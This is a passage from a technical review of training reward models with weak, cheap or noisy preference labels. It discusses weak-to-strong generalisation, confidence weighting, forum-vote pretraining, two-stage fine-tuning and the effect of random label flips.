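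Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Plain fine-tuning on the small model's labels gave very different results on their three kinds of task:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | More than 20% even with very weak labelling models, often above 50% for the largest students |
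| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labelling models, above 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Student models outperformed the models that labelled their data in nearly every case, but reward models recovered the least of the performance lost to weak labels. One possible reason is that pretrained models represent whether one sentence contradicts another much more clearly than what ChatGPT's annotators liked. The preference data was OpenAI's own, so outsiders couldn't repeat the reward-model experiments.

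The best-known improvement was a confidence loss, an extra term that makes the student more confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest labelling model and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels, helped on chess but did not improve reward models.

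These results come from models that have long been replaced. They showed that a student can outperform the model that labelled its training data, and gave early evidence that training on a weaker model's labels works poorly for preferences.

### When the student copies the mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and the labelling model agreed. If a student matched its labelling model only where that model was right, their agreement could not exceed the labelling model's accuracy. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students had copied some errors.

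The student models copied the labelling model more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the labelling model, its accuracy on gold labels often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all the data once. The fall came from learning the labelling model's errors, not from ordinary overfitting to repeated examples. For reward models, stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the gap recovered. Burns and colleagues didn't count this as a valid method, because finding that moment takes gold labels, which people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have. A developer who only wants to save money on labels does have some, and can hold back a few hundred to decide when to stop.

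Larger students agreed with the labelling model's errors less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate those errors. Two theoretical papers from 2024 help explain how this can happen.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that minimises squared error. Let $t$ be the correct value for an example, $w$ the labelling model's value and $s$ the student's. Assume that the functions the student can learn form a convex set (averaging any two gives another member), that the correct function is among them, and that the student finds the member closest to $w$. Then

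$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(w-t)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big].$$

The student's mean squared error is lower than the labelling model's by at least the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels. If the labelling model's error is 0.10 and that difference is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07. Because $s$ is the closest point of a convex set to $w$, the angle at $s$ between $w$ and $t$ is at least a right angle, so the squared distance from $w$ to $t$ is at least the sum of the squared distances from $w$ to $s$ and from $s$ to $t$. If the student is flexible enough to reproduce every label, the difference is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

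The assumptions are demanding, but they fit a student that trains only a linear layer on frozen features, if those features can express the correct function. Developers normally train all of a reward model's weights with a cross-entropy loss, which violates both the convexity and squared-error assumptions. If the student cannot represent the correct function, its disagreements with the labels may be new errors rather than corrections.

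Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student which treats similar examples alike corrects an isolated labelling error, because copying it would contradict the labels on neighbouring examples. If the neighbours share the error, there is no such conflict to make the student correct it.

Both arguments depend on the labelling model's errors being hard for the student to imitate. A large language model can easily detect preferences for length, politeness or a confident tone, so a labelling model that relies on them is a poor teacher even if its overall accuracy is decent.

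### Tests on datasets the student hasn't seen

Burns and colleagues tested each student on data similar to its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on other datasets as well. In one pair of models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) labelled data for Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In the other, Qwen3 (1.7 billion) labelled data for a larger Qwen3 (8 billion). Three datasets covered helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three covered harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

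For each dataset, the small model trained on the gold labels of half the training pairs. It then produced soft labels for the other half, and the 8-billion-parameter student trained on those with the usual cross-entropy loss. The student was tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and, with no further training, on pairs from the other two datasets in its category. This gave 12 tests on the same dataset and 24 on a different one, each averaged over three runs.

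The datasets within a category differ a great deal. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. Human annotators chose between responses in some datasets, while GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback.

Write $A_m(S,T)$ for the accuracy on dataset $T$ of a student trained on dataset $S$, and $A_w(S,T)$ for the accuracy of its labelling model. Le and colleagues use three measures. The raw gain is the student's advantage at home:

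$$\text{WRG}=A_m(S,S)-A_w(S,S).$$

The absolute gain elsewhere is the same difference on another dataset:

$$\text{AOG}=A_m(S,T)-A_w(S,T).$$

The net transfer score subtracts any loss at home from the gain elsewhere:

$$\text{NTS}=\text{AOG}-\max(0,\,-\text{WRG}).$$

For example, a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with the confidence loss scored 71.9% on that dataset, 2.1 points below its labelling model. On Anthropic Helpful it scored 61.0%, 8.1 points above the labelling model. Its net transfer score is therefore about 5.9. The 8.1-point gain is large partly because the labelling model was right on only 53% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs, barely better than chance.

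Gains on the dataset used for training may not carry over to other datasets. The plainly trained Llama student gained 3.1 points on Anthropic Harmless but nothing on RAIL. The clearest failure came from SEAM, a method in which the strong pretrained model writes reasons and the small model uses them to pick a label. With Qwen trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, SEAM gained 3.4 points on that dataset but lost 8.5 on Anthropic Harmless.

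The full results are less alarming than these examples. Plainly trained students were more accurate than their labelling models in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. Their average gain in those tests was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on their home datasets. They still scored 6.4 points below an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the unfamiliar dataset's own gold labels. But Le and colleagues also trained a strong model on gold labels from the student's home dataset, and it scored 5.2 points below the same model. Only the remaining 1.2 points come from using a small model's labels. Most of the gap exists because preference datasets disagree with each other, which would also affect a reward model trained entirely on human labels.

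The confidence loss made little difference to these reward models. Compared with plain training, it improved accuracy on the training distribution in 6 of 12 cases. On average, it lowered accuracy there by half a point and raised accuracy on other distributions by a tenth of a point. Burns and colleagues saw similar results on language tasks when the two models were fairly close in size.

### How a student recovers 1,537.5% of a gap

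One of Le and colleagues' results at home is a performance gap recovered of 1,537.5%. It belongs to the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The labelling model scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 89.20%, so

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{89.20-87.97}{88.05-87.97}=\frac{1.23}{0.08}=1537.5\%.$$

The student gained only 1.2 points. The percentage is huge because its denominator, the gain from gold labels, was just 0.08 points, or one pair in a test set of 1,222. Accuracies varied by about half a point from run to run. If the ceiling model had got two more pairs wrong, the denominator would have been −0.08, and the same student would have recovered about −1,500%.

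The formula assumes that gold labels set an upper limit and that this limit is well above the labelling model. Here the student beat the limit, and the gap between the limit and the labelling model was too small to measure. Gains in percentage points are safer in such cases. Over the 12 in-domain tests, the plainly trained students gained an average of 1.2 points out of a possible 2.2, or 54% of the combined gap. This is far above the 10% from 2023, but the models here were much closer in size and already instruction-tuned, so the two figures don't show that the method has improved.

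### Anchoring the student's representations

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset makes the student forget general features that would help on others. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before this training. For every response, they compare the two networks' internal representations at the last layer. Let $h_t$ be the student's list of $d$ numbers for token $t$, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy's list, and $n$ the number of tokens in response $y$. The distance is

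$$D(y)=\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big\|h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\|^2,$$

where the sum leaves out the prompt. The loss for a pair with responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ is the soft-label loss plus a penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{soft}}+\lambda\big[D(y_a)+D(y_b)\big].$$

The idea resembles the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, but it applies to the network's internal numbers rather than its output probabilities. In the run that Le and colleagues timed, training took 14% longer. The frozen copy is needed only during training.

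| Training | Points below ceiling at home | Points below ceiling elsewhere | Part of the second gap due to the small model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| With confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| With anchoring | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on the three transfer measures. That count is slightly inflated because the absolute gain and the net transfer score are identical whenever a student doesn't lose in-distribution accuracy, so many results are counted twice. On plain accuracy, anchoring came first in 11 of the 24 out-of-distribution tests. The strong models trained on gold labels had no anchoring and might have improved with it, so the 0.23 probably understates the loss from using the small model's labels.

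The worst failure was the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3. With anchoring, it scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.6 points below its labelling model and about as far below the plainly trained student. Changing the penalty's weight or layer didn't fix this. A strong model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels also did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small labelling model, which suggests that the datasets conflict in a way no penalty on the student can resolve.

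Anchoring may not work for the reason Le and colleagues propose. In one setting, Llama trained on HelpSteer3, they also tried ways of limiting change that take less compute. Stopping early raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 3.8 points, so some of the benefit comes from training less. On UltraFeedback, a penalty on changes to the model's weights did better than anchoring (9.0 points against 7.9), but on Anthropic Helpful it did much worse (4.2 against 8.2). The smallest of the three anchoring weights they tried worked best. Stronger anchoring kept the representations closer to the original but gave lower accuracy.

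Le and colleagues also had the Llama reward models choose the best of four UltraFeedback responses, which is closer to how a developer would use them. After training on HelpSteer3, the anchored model picked the top response 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the plain model and 25% for random choice.

These results don't show that a developer should put a small model between the human labels and the large reward model, since the same labels could train the large model directly. The strong models trained on gold labels give a rough idea of how well that would work. At home, they were a point more accurate than the plain students and about as accurate as the anchored ones. If the developer also had unlabelled pairs, the large model could then label them for self-training. A small labelling model makes sense mainly when there are so many pairs that running a large model on all of them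 is too expensive.

### A 125-million-parameter annotator

Two papers claim that a tiny model's labels can replace human ones. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, one of the smallest models in Meta's 2022 OPT family. They trained it on part of HH-RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and used its implicit reward to label the rest. They then used DPO to train larger policies on these labels and compared them with policies trained on the human labels for the same pairs.

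The small model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Even so, a separate reward model scored responses from policies trained using its labels as high as or higher than responses from policies trained using human labels. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of policy, each won about half the time, but with 100 prompts per student, that result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 40% to 60%.

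Tao and Li attribute this to the poor quality of human labels. Where OPT-125M and the annotators disagreed, the separate reward model rated OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of cases. In one, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, and the annotator preferred a reply that asked the user a question over one that named kale and broccoli. Their point about label quality is a fair criticism of Burns and colleagues, who judged their reward models by accuracy on human labels. But the separate reward model rated the annotators' choice higher in the other 55.7% of disagreements, so by its scores the human labels were somewhat better overall.

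In a more surprising experiment, Tao and Li trained a policy only on the pairs where OPT-125M contradicted the human labels. Its average reward rose from about 2.2 to 4.0, compared with 4.8 for a policy trained on all of OPT-125M's labels. Labels that were all wrong by human standards apparently improved the policy, but the 2.2 is the score of a pretrained model with no fine-tuning. Tao and Li first taught each policy to imitate the responses its labels favoured, and much of the gain could have come from learning to answer like an assistant, whichever response in each pair it imitated. A policy trained only with the imitation step would have been a better baseline.

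### Weighting each label by confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, changed how the small model learns and how the student uses its labels. They modified OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B to output a single number and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes it a small reward model. Its labels matched human ones on 64.8% of pairs, averaged over the two models and three sets of HH-RLHF data, compared with 54.9% for Tao and Li's procedure. Training also took half as long.

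Suppose the small model scores the two responses $r_c$ and $r_r$, where $r_c$ is the higher. It considers its choice correct with probability $q=\sigma(r_c-r_r)$. Afzali and colleagues multiply the pair's loss by

$$C=2\big(\sigma(r_c-r_r)-0.5\big)=2q-1.$$

This weight is the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong. It is 0 at $q=0.5$, 0.2 at 0.6, and 0.8 at 0.9. The weight changes gradually, whereas a confidence threshold keeps or drops whole pairs. Weighting the pairs this way scored higher than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40%. A milder weight, equal to $q$ and so never below 0.5, scored about three points lower.

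A weighted hard label also differs from a soft label. In the South African example, a soft label of 0.6 narrowed the gap between the two scores, whereas a hard label weighted for the same confidence would slowly widen it, since the slope of the loss would be $0.2\times(0.69-1)=-0.06$.

### Do 20–30% of the human labels suffice?

Afzali and colleagues report that a small model trained on 30% of the human labels, labelling the other 70% of pairs, produces a better policy than all the human labels do. The scores show how often a separate reward model preferred the trained policy's response to that of the fine-tuned model it started from:

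| Data | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, 30% and weighting | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, 30% and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both together | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The weighted version wins seven of the eight comparisons. With 20% of the labels, it scored 70.3% against 69.7% for all of them.

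Each figure comes from one training run. The 0.6-point lead behind the 20% claim is too small to be meaningful, because even with all 3,805 test prompts, a score near 70% would have a 95% interval of about 1.5 points either way, before adding variation between runs. The larger gaps are better evidence, but the baselines aren't stable. Qwen2.5-7B trained on human labels for both qualities scores 71.1% in one of the paper's comparisons and 61.8% in another that appears to use the same set-up. The second comparison led Afzali and colleagues to confidence weighting. Training on the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about gave a score of 71.3%, nearly ten points above the human-label baseline in that comparison, but the lead would have been only 0.2 points over the baseline in the first.

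Another weakness is that a reward model, rather than people, rated the responses. A small model is probably most confident about pairs that differ in some obvious way. If the scoring model rewards the same features, a policy trained on those pairs will score well whether or not people would prefer it. GPT-4 also favoured the weighted policies on average, which makes this problem less likely. But that check compared them with policies trained on human labels for the same 70% of pairs, so it doesn't test the claim about the full set.

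The most important limitation for reward models is that both papers trained policies, and a policy's score is a poor measure of label quality. When Afzali and colleagues reproduced Tao and Li's method, its labels matched the human ones on only 52% of HH-RLHF pairs, which is close to chance. Across eight students, the policies trained on those labels still scored 64.7% on average, against 63.6% for the policies trained on human labels. A reward model trained on labels that are right 52% of the time would have very little to learn from. Either the human labels were also nearly useless for this purpose or the score hardly depends on the labels, and in both cases good policy scores don't show that the labels would train a good reward model.

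A proper test would multiply the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss by the same weight, train the model several times, and compare its accuracy on careful human labels with that of a reward model trained on all the human data. The weight is easy to add. The closest existing evidence comes from Le and colleagues' reward models, where students trained without the weight scored about a point below the ceiling on in-distribution test data. The small models in that study were trained on half of the gold labels rather than a fifth.

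Confidence weighting also doesn't remove errors that the small model is confident about. Afzali and colleagues added harmful responses, labelled as preferred, to the human data used to train the small model. As their share rose from 5% to 20%, the policy's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% with Tao and Li's method. Weighting made the drop smaller, but the larger model still learned from the small model's errors.

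The labels also became much less useful when the student wrote the responses. In one experiment, the student, Qwen2.5-3B, generated new pairs throughout its training and the small model labelled them. On HH-RLHF, the student scored 55.1% with confidence weighting, compared with 85.3% when an existing reward model of about the same size chose the labels. On Reddit summaries it scored 46.2%, worse than the model it started from. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to the small model having learned only from the fixed human dataset, whose responses looked quite different from the student's.

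## Training first on many cheap labels, then on a few good ones

Developers can reuse a labelling model's weights as well as its labels. They train one network on millions of cheap preference labels, then continue training it on a few thousand good ones. They hope the cheap labels teach the network to recognise things like factual errors and irrelevant answers, so that it needs the good labels only to learn how much each one matters.

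### What the second stage keeps

A simplified reward model shows what carries over. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, such as its length or whether it contains a joke. For one feature, let $w_c$ be the weight after training on the cheap labels, and $w_g$ the weight that fits the good labels best. Near its minimum, the loss on the good labels is roughly a parabola with some curvature $h$. If the features vary independently, each step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to $w_g$ by $1-\eta h$. After $k$ steps the weight is

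$$w_k = w_g + (1-\eta h)^k\,(w_c - w_g).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, $h$ is the average of $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is how much the feature differs between the two responses in a pair. If the feature rarely differs within the good pairs, $h$ is small and fine-tuning barely changes the weight learned from the cheap labels. Suppose $\eta h$ is 0.01 for length, because the good pairs often differ in length, and 0.0001 for jokes, because few of the responses contain any. After 300 steps, the gap between the weight learned from the cheap labels and the one that fits the good labels has shrunk to 5% of its original size for length, but only to 97% for jokes.

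This is also why the good labels come last. If training ended with the cheap labels, they would pull almost every weight back to $w_c$, since a dataset of millions of pairs varies in almost every feature. Mixing the two sets would produce a compromise dominated by the larger set.

A learning rate ten times higher in the second stage would leave 74% of the gap for jokes instead of 97%, but it would also make the network fit chance patterns in a small dataset more closely. The formula is only a rough guide because real networks change their features as they train.

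### Votes and vandalism in 2021

Askell and colleagues called the first stage preference model pretraining. They took their pairs from three public sources:

| Source | Better text | Worse text | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | An answer with a higher score | Another answer to the same question | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | A comment thread whose last comment has more upvotes | The same thread with a different last comment | 1.1 million |
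| Wikipedia | A section after an editor reverted suspected vandalism | The same section before the repair | 1.4 million |

The Stack Exchange score was $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Answers with 7 and 8 upvotes both score 3, so they don't form a pair, while an answer with 15 upvotes scores 4. The Reddit data came only from a list of communities considered good, excluding one about moral judgements because it overlapped with a test.

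They then changed the pretraining task. For a pair in which A beat B, the model learned to score A higher with the word "GOOD" in front than with "BAD" in front, and the reverse for B, instead of comparing A with B. Networks pretrained this way were about 5 points more accurate after fine-tuning on 500 pairs than networks pretrained on the original comparisons, and about 2 points more accurate after 5,000 pairs. This surprised some of the researchers, because the original comparisons contain more information.

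Their explanation is that a network trained on comparisons learns a detailed ranking, which fine-tuning has to reorder if people in the new dataset rank things differently. They tested this with 676 meaningless symbols in a random order. Networks first learned a version of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and were then fine-tuned on the original order. More swaps made fine-tuning less efficient, and beyond some point the network learned more slowly than one with no pretraining. A network that had learned only which symbols were in the top half did about as well as one pretrained on the 40-swap version.

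The first stage also needed a loss that trained the network to predict the words of the better text. With the preference loss alone, pretraining helped when there were few fine-tuning pairs but eventually did worse than no pretraining. Askell and colleagues suspect that the network was learning trivial features such as length. Word prediction alone gave almost no benefit, so the gain from the combination didn't come just from training on more forum text.

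The fine-tuning data were human comparisons of summaries, a test of common-sense story endings, and five sets of ethics questions. With 500 pairs, pretraining clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but had no effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models still gained, but less. The learning rate was a tenth of the language-model pretraining rate in the first stage and a hundredth in the second. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning pairs, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models would judge unfamiliar responses.

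### WorldPM's 15 million pairs

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. Stack Exchange gave the best results on all five groups of tests. On the RMB benchmark, the model trained on Stack Exchange was 76.7% accurate, against 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. Training on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 75.0%, although most of RMB has nothing to do with mathematics.

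They then made about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over them. The reply with more net votes won, and acceptance by the person who asked counted as one extra upvote. Learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ made little difference in a test on the 7-billion model. Whether more training helped depended on the kind of test:

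- On adversarial pairs, where one response looks good but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective pairs, where a check against a known answer or a set of tests decides which response is correct, size mattered a great deal. The 1.5-billion model improved on none of six test sets. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six.
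- On subjective pairs, labelled by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4, no model kept improving.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective test labels favor long answers, while the model was learning not to favor them. Early in training, it was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs where voters preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. Further training mostly raised the second figure. After a correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but more data still didn't help, so length can't be the whole explanation.

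The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a moment of epiphany, in which the model learned a more general representation of preferences. A drop in one training run is weak evidence for that, and the version saved at 5 million pairs had already shown substantial gains after fine-tuning.

### How much is left after fine-tuning

The next experiment fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion models on three preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and a collection from RLHFlow (800,000). Each run started either from the forum-trained model or from the ordinary language model. The table gives the advantage of the forum-trained start in percentage points, averaged over the tests in each category and corrected for length and formatting:

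| Tests | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The forum stage is most useful when good labels are scarce. It helped in every category with 7,000 pairs, but the 72-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing with 800,000. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, so gains and losses below a point may be noise. The datasets also differ in ways other than size. For example, UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, although the paper counts it as human preference data.

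Fine-tuning also lowered WorldPM's accuracy on an adversarial test set. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM was right on around 90% of pairs in two of these sets. On one of them, which inserts factual errors into chat responses, the 72-billion-parameter model scored between 79% and 85% afterwards, whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts the simple features involved. They don't report whether a lower learning rate or fewer steps would have preserved them.

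The gains carried over to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's in-house preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a policy. With the WorldPM version, the policy's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on their own coding test, from 61.2 to 66.2 on instruction following, and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. It rose less in mathematics (2.3 points) and open-ended questions (1.1 points). On public benchmarks, the score rose from 91.1 to 93.1 on Arena-Hard and barely changed on the other two.

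### What a vote measures

Readers vote for replies they like, so on a forum that people read for fun, a joke can beat a correct answer. The count also depends on how many people see a reply. An early reply has longer to collect votes, and one that is already popular may appear higher on the page. Neither Askell and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues adjust for posting time. A developer could do so by keeping only pairs in which the later reply has more votes, since a head start can't explain its lead.

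It seems natural to trust a large margin of votes more than a small one. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, turn vote counts $v_1$ and $v_2$ into a soft label:

$$q=\frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c}.$$

The constant $c$ pulls the label towards one half when there are few votes. In the paper's example, a Reddit user asks whether other people reduce the sugar in recipes. A comment explaining how sugar balances rich ingredients has 101 votes, and three comments about personal taste have 15, 14 and 9. With $c=1$, the label is 0.91 for 101 votes against 9 but only 0.52 for 15 against 14, whereas a hard label would be 1 in both cases.

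The formula assumes that each vote is an independent choice between the two comments. Reddit users can upvote both, or vote for one without seeing the other, so 101 votes to 9 doesn't mean 91% of readers preferred the first. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from large margins on Stack Exchange. Models trained only on pairs 1–2 votes apart averaged 70.3% over five groups of tests, compared with 70.7% for models trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart.

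Cho and colleagues tested their labels by training policies directly, without a separate reward model. With LLaMA 7B, a policy trained by direct preference optimisation on hard labels beat its starting point in only 42.1% of comparisons on Reddit prompts. Vote-based soft labels raised this to 51.8%. But giving every winner the same label of 0.7 reached 48.4%, and the standard deviations are over 2 points, so most of the improvement may come from any softening of the labels rather than the votes themselves.

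Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that some votes favor the worse answer. They used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to find Stack Exchange pairs where it disagreed with the voters, then trained new models only on those pairs. The new models scored about 16–20% on RewardBench, far below chance. Reversing their verdicts would have given 80–84%, about the same as training on pairs where the reward model and the voters agreed. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue against filtering out the disputed pairs, because doing so makes the new model copy the old one's preferences. That is a real risk, but by the benchmarks' standards the old model was usually right in these disagreements. Filtering improved results only slightly with Stack Exchange data and much more with Quora data.

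Whether fine-tuning removes a preference learned from forum data depends on whether the good labels test for it. The forum stage helped with length. Without the correction for style, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 alone scored 63.8% on a set of misleading pairs, and starting from WorldPM raised this to 82.4%. Wang and colleagues measured only length and formatting, not jokes or popularity, and they acknowledge that emotional and cultural preferences are harder to capture.

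### Cohere's two stages

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, describes a reward model trained in the same order but without forum votes as its stated source:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 4 million, lower quality | About 350,000, high quality |
| Labels | Written by an ensemble of reward models | Strength of human preference, ensemble labels or fixed values |
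| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | $4\times10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |

The second stage uses about an eleventh as much data as the first, but its batches are 64 times smaller, so it makes between five and six times as many updates. Its peak learning rate is 13 times lower.

Both stages use the soft-label loss. The second stage fixes the label at 0.999 for a gold-standard preference and 0.5 for a gold-standard tie. A label of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.999/0.001)=6.9$ between the two scores, so even the most certain labels have a finite target.

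If the ensemble's label for a pair contradicts the human annotation, Cohere moves the pair to the first stage. This keeps doubtful labels out of the final training, but it also removes the pairs that the annotator got right and the existing reward models got wrong, which are the ones a new model could learn most from. The first stage presumably uses the ensemble's label for these pairs, so the human annotation is lost.

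Cohere says it used two stages because reward models memorise their data, and their performance collapses on a second pass over it. That explains why Cohere wanted millions of other pairs instead of repeating the 350,000 good ones, but not why the good pairs should come last instead of being mixed in. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and 72.3% on RMB, but Cohere's description includes no comparison with a mixed or reversed order.

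### Good labels that guide the cheap ones

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses good labels at the beginning instead. Language models guided by human judgements check tens of millions of public preference pairs, and the final reward models are trained on the result. Labels and filters carry over between the two stages, but model weights do not.

The first stage runs for eight rounds and collects about a million pairs. People verify some of them under a strict protocol, using search engines for facts and running code to check that it works. Each round then has three steps:

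1. Train a reward model on the pseudo-labelled pairs, and keep the version that is most accurate on the human-verified ones.
2. For each human-verified pair, find similar unverified pairs, with more of them where the reward model did badly. If it gives the correct response a probability $p$ of at most 0.5, retrieve eight pairs. Otherwise retrieve $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at $p=0.6$ and one at $p=0.95$.
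3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their verdicts.

In the second stage, nobody labels pairs by hand. A pair keeps its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agrees with it. Otherwise, the language models label the pair again. Another filter keeps a pair if its original label matches the preferences of both a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs and at least one of the other judges. About 26 million of the 40 million pairs remain.

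Liu and colleagues ran ablations to measure how much the human labels contribute, but only on the first round because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering by language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the language models' prompt improved the score by 0.9 points over plain machine labelling. Many of the public labels originally came from language models, which may be why filtering with such models added so little without human guidance.

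Human annotators also improved the score more when they had help. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it from 71.0 to 71.4. With machine-written notes on what a good answer should contain, they raised it to 72.1, and with the full protocol to 74.2. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before annotation, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real, but the 3.2-point gain clearly is.

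In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set. With curation, scores kept rising as the data grew, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. WorldPM did gain from 15 million unfiltered pairs, but it trained on them before the good labels instead of alongside them. The data differ too much to tell whether the order explains the different results.

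The best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the average to 88.6%. Many of the discarded labels were evidently wrong in a consistent way, so reversing them recovered useful information that deleting the pairs would have lost.

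## How random label errors pass through the two stages

Random errors follow no pattern, unlike the consistent errors that Liu and colleagues could reverse. In the simplest case, every label has the same probability $\eta$ of being flipped, whatever the two responses contain. Real errors are less uniform, but this case has exact formulas that show which damage more data can repair.

### What flips do to a preference

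Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer the first response. A label favours the first response if the correct label did and no flip occurred, or if the correct label favoured the second and a flip reversed it. The probability in the noisy data is therefore

$$p' = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)p.$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\eta=0.2$, this gives $p'=0.74$. Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p'-\tfrac12=(1-2\eta)(p-\tfrac12)$, so flips multiply the preference's distance from one half by $1-2\eta$. When $\eta$ is below one half, most labels for such a pair still favour the better response. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it most favour the worse response.

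The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model predicts $p'$, so the gap between the two scores settles at the log-odds of $p'$. In the example, it falls from $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26)=1.05$. Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, because no gap can exceed $\log\big((1-\eta)/\eta\big)$, which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%:

| True gap | True preference | Preference after 20% flips | Gap after 20% flips |
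|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 |

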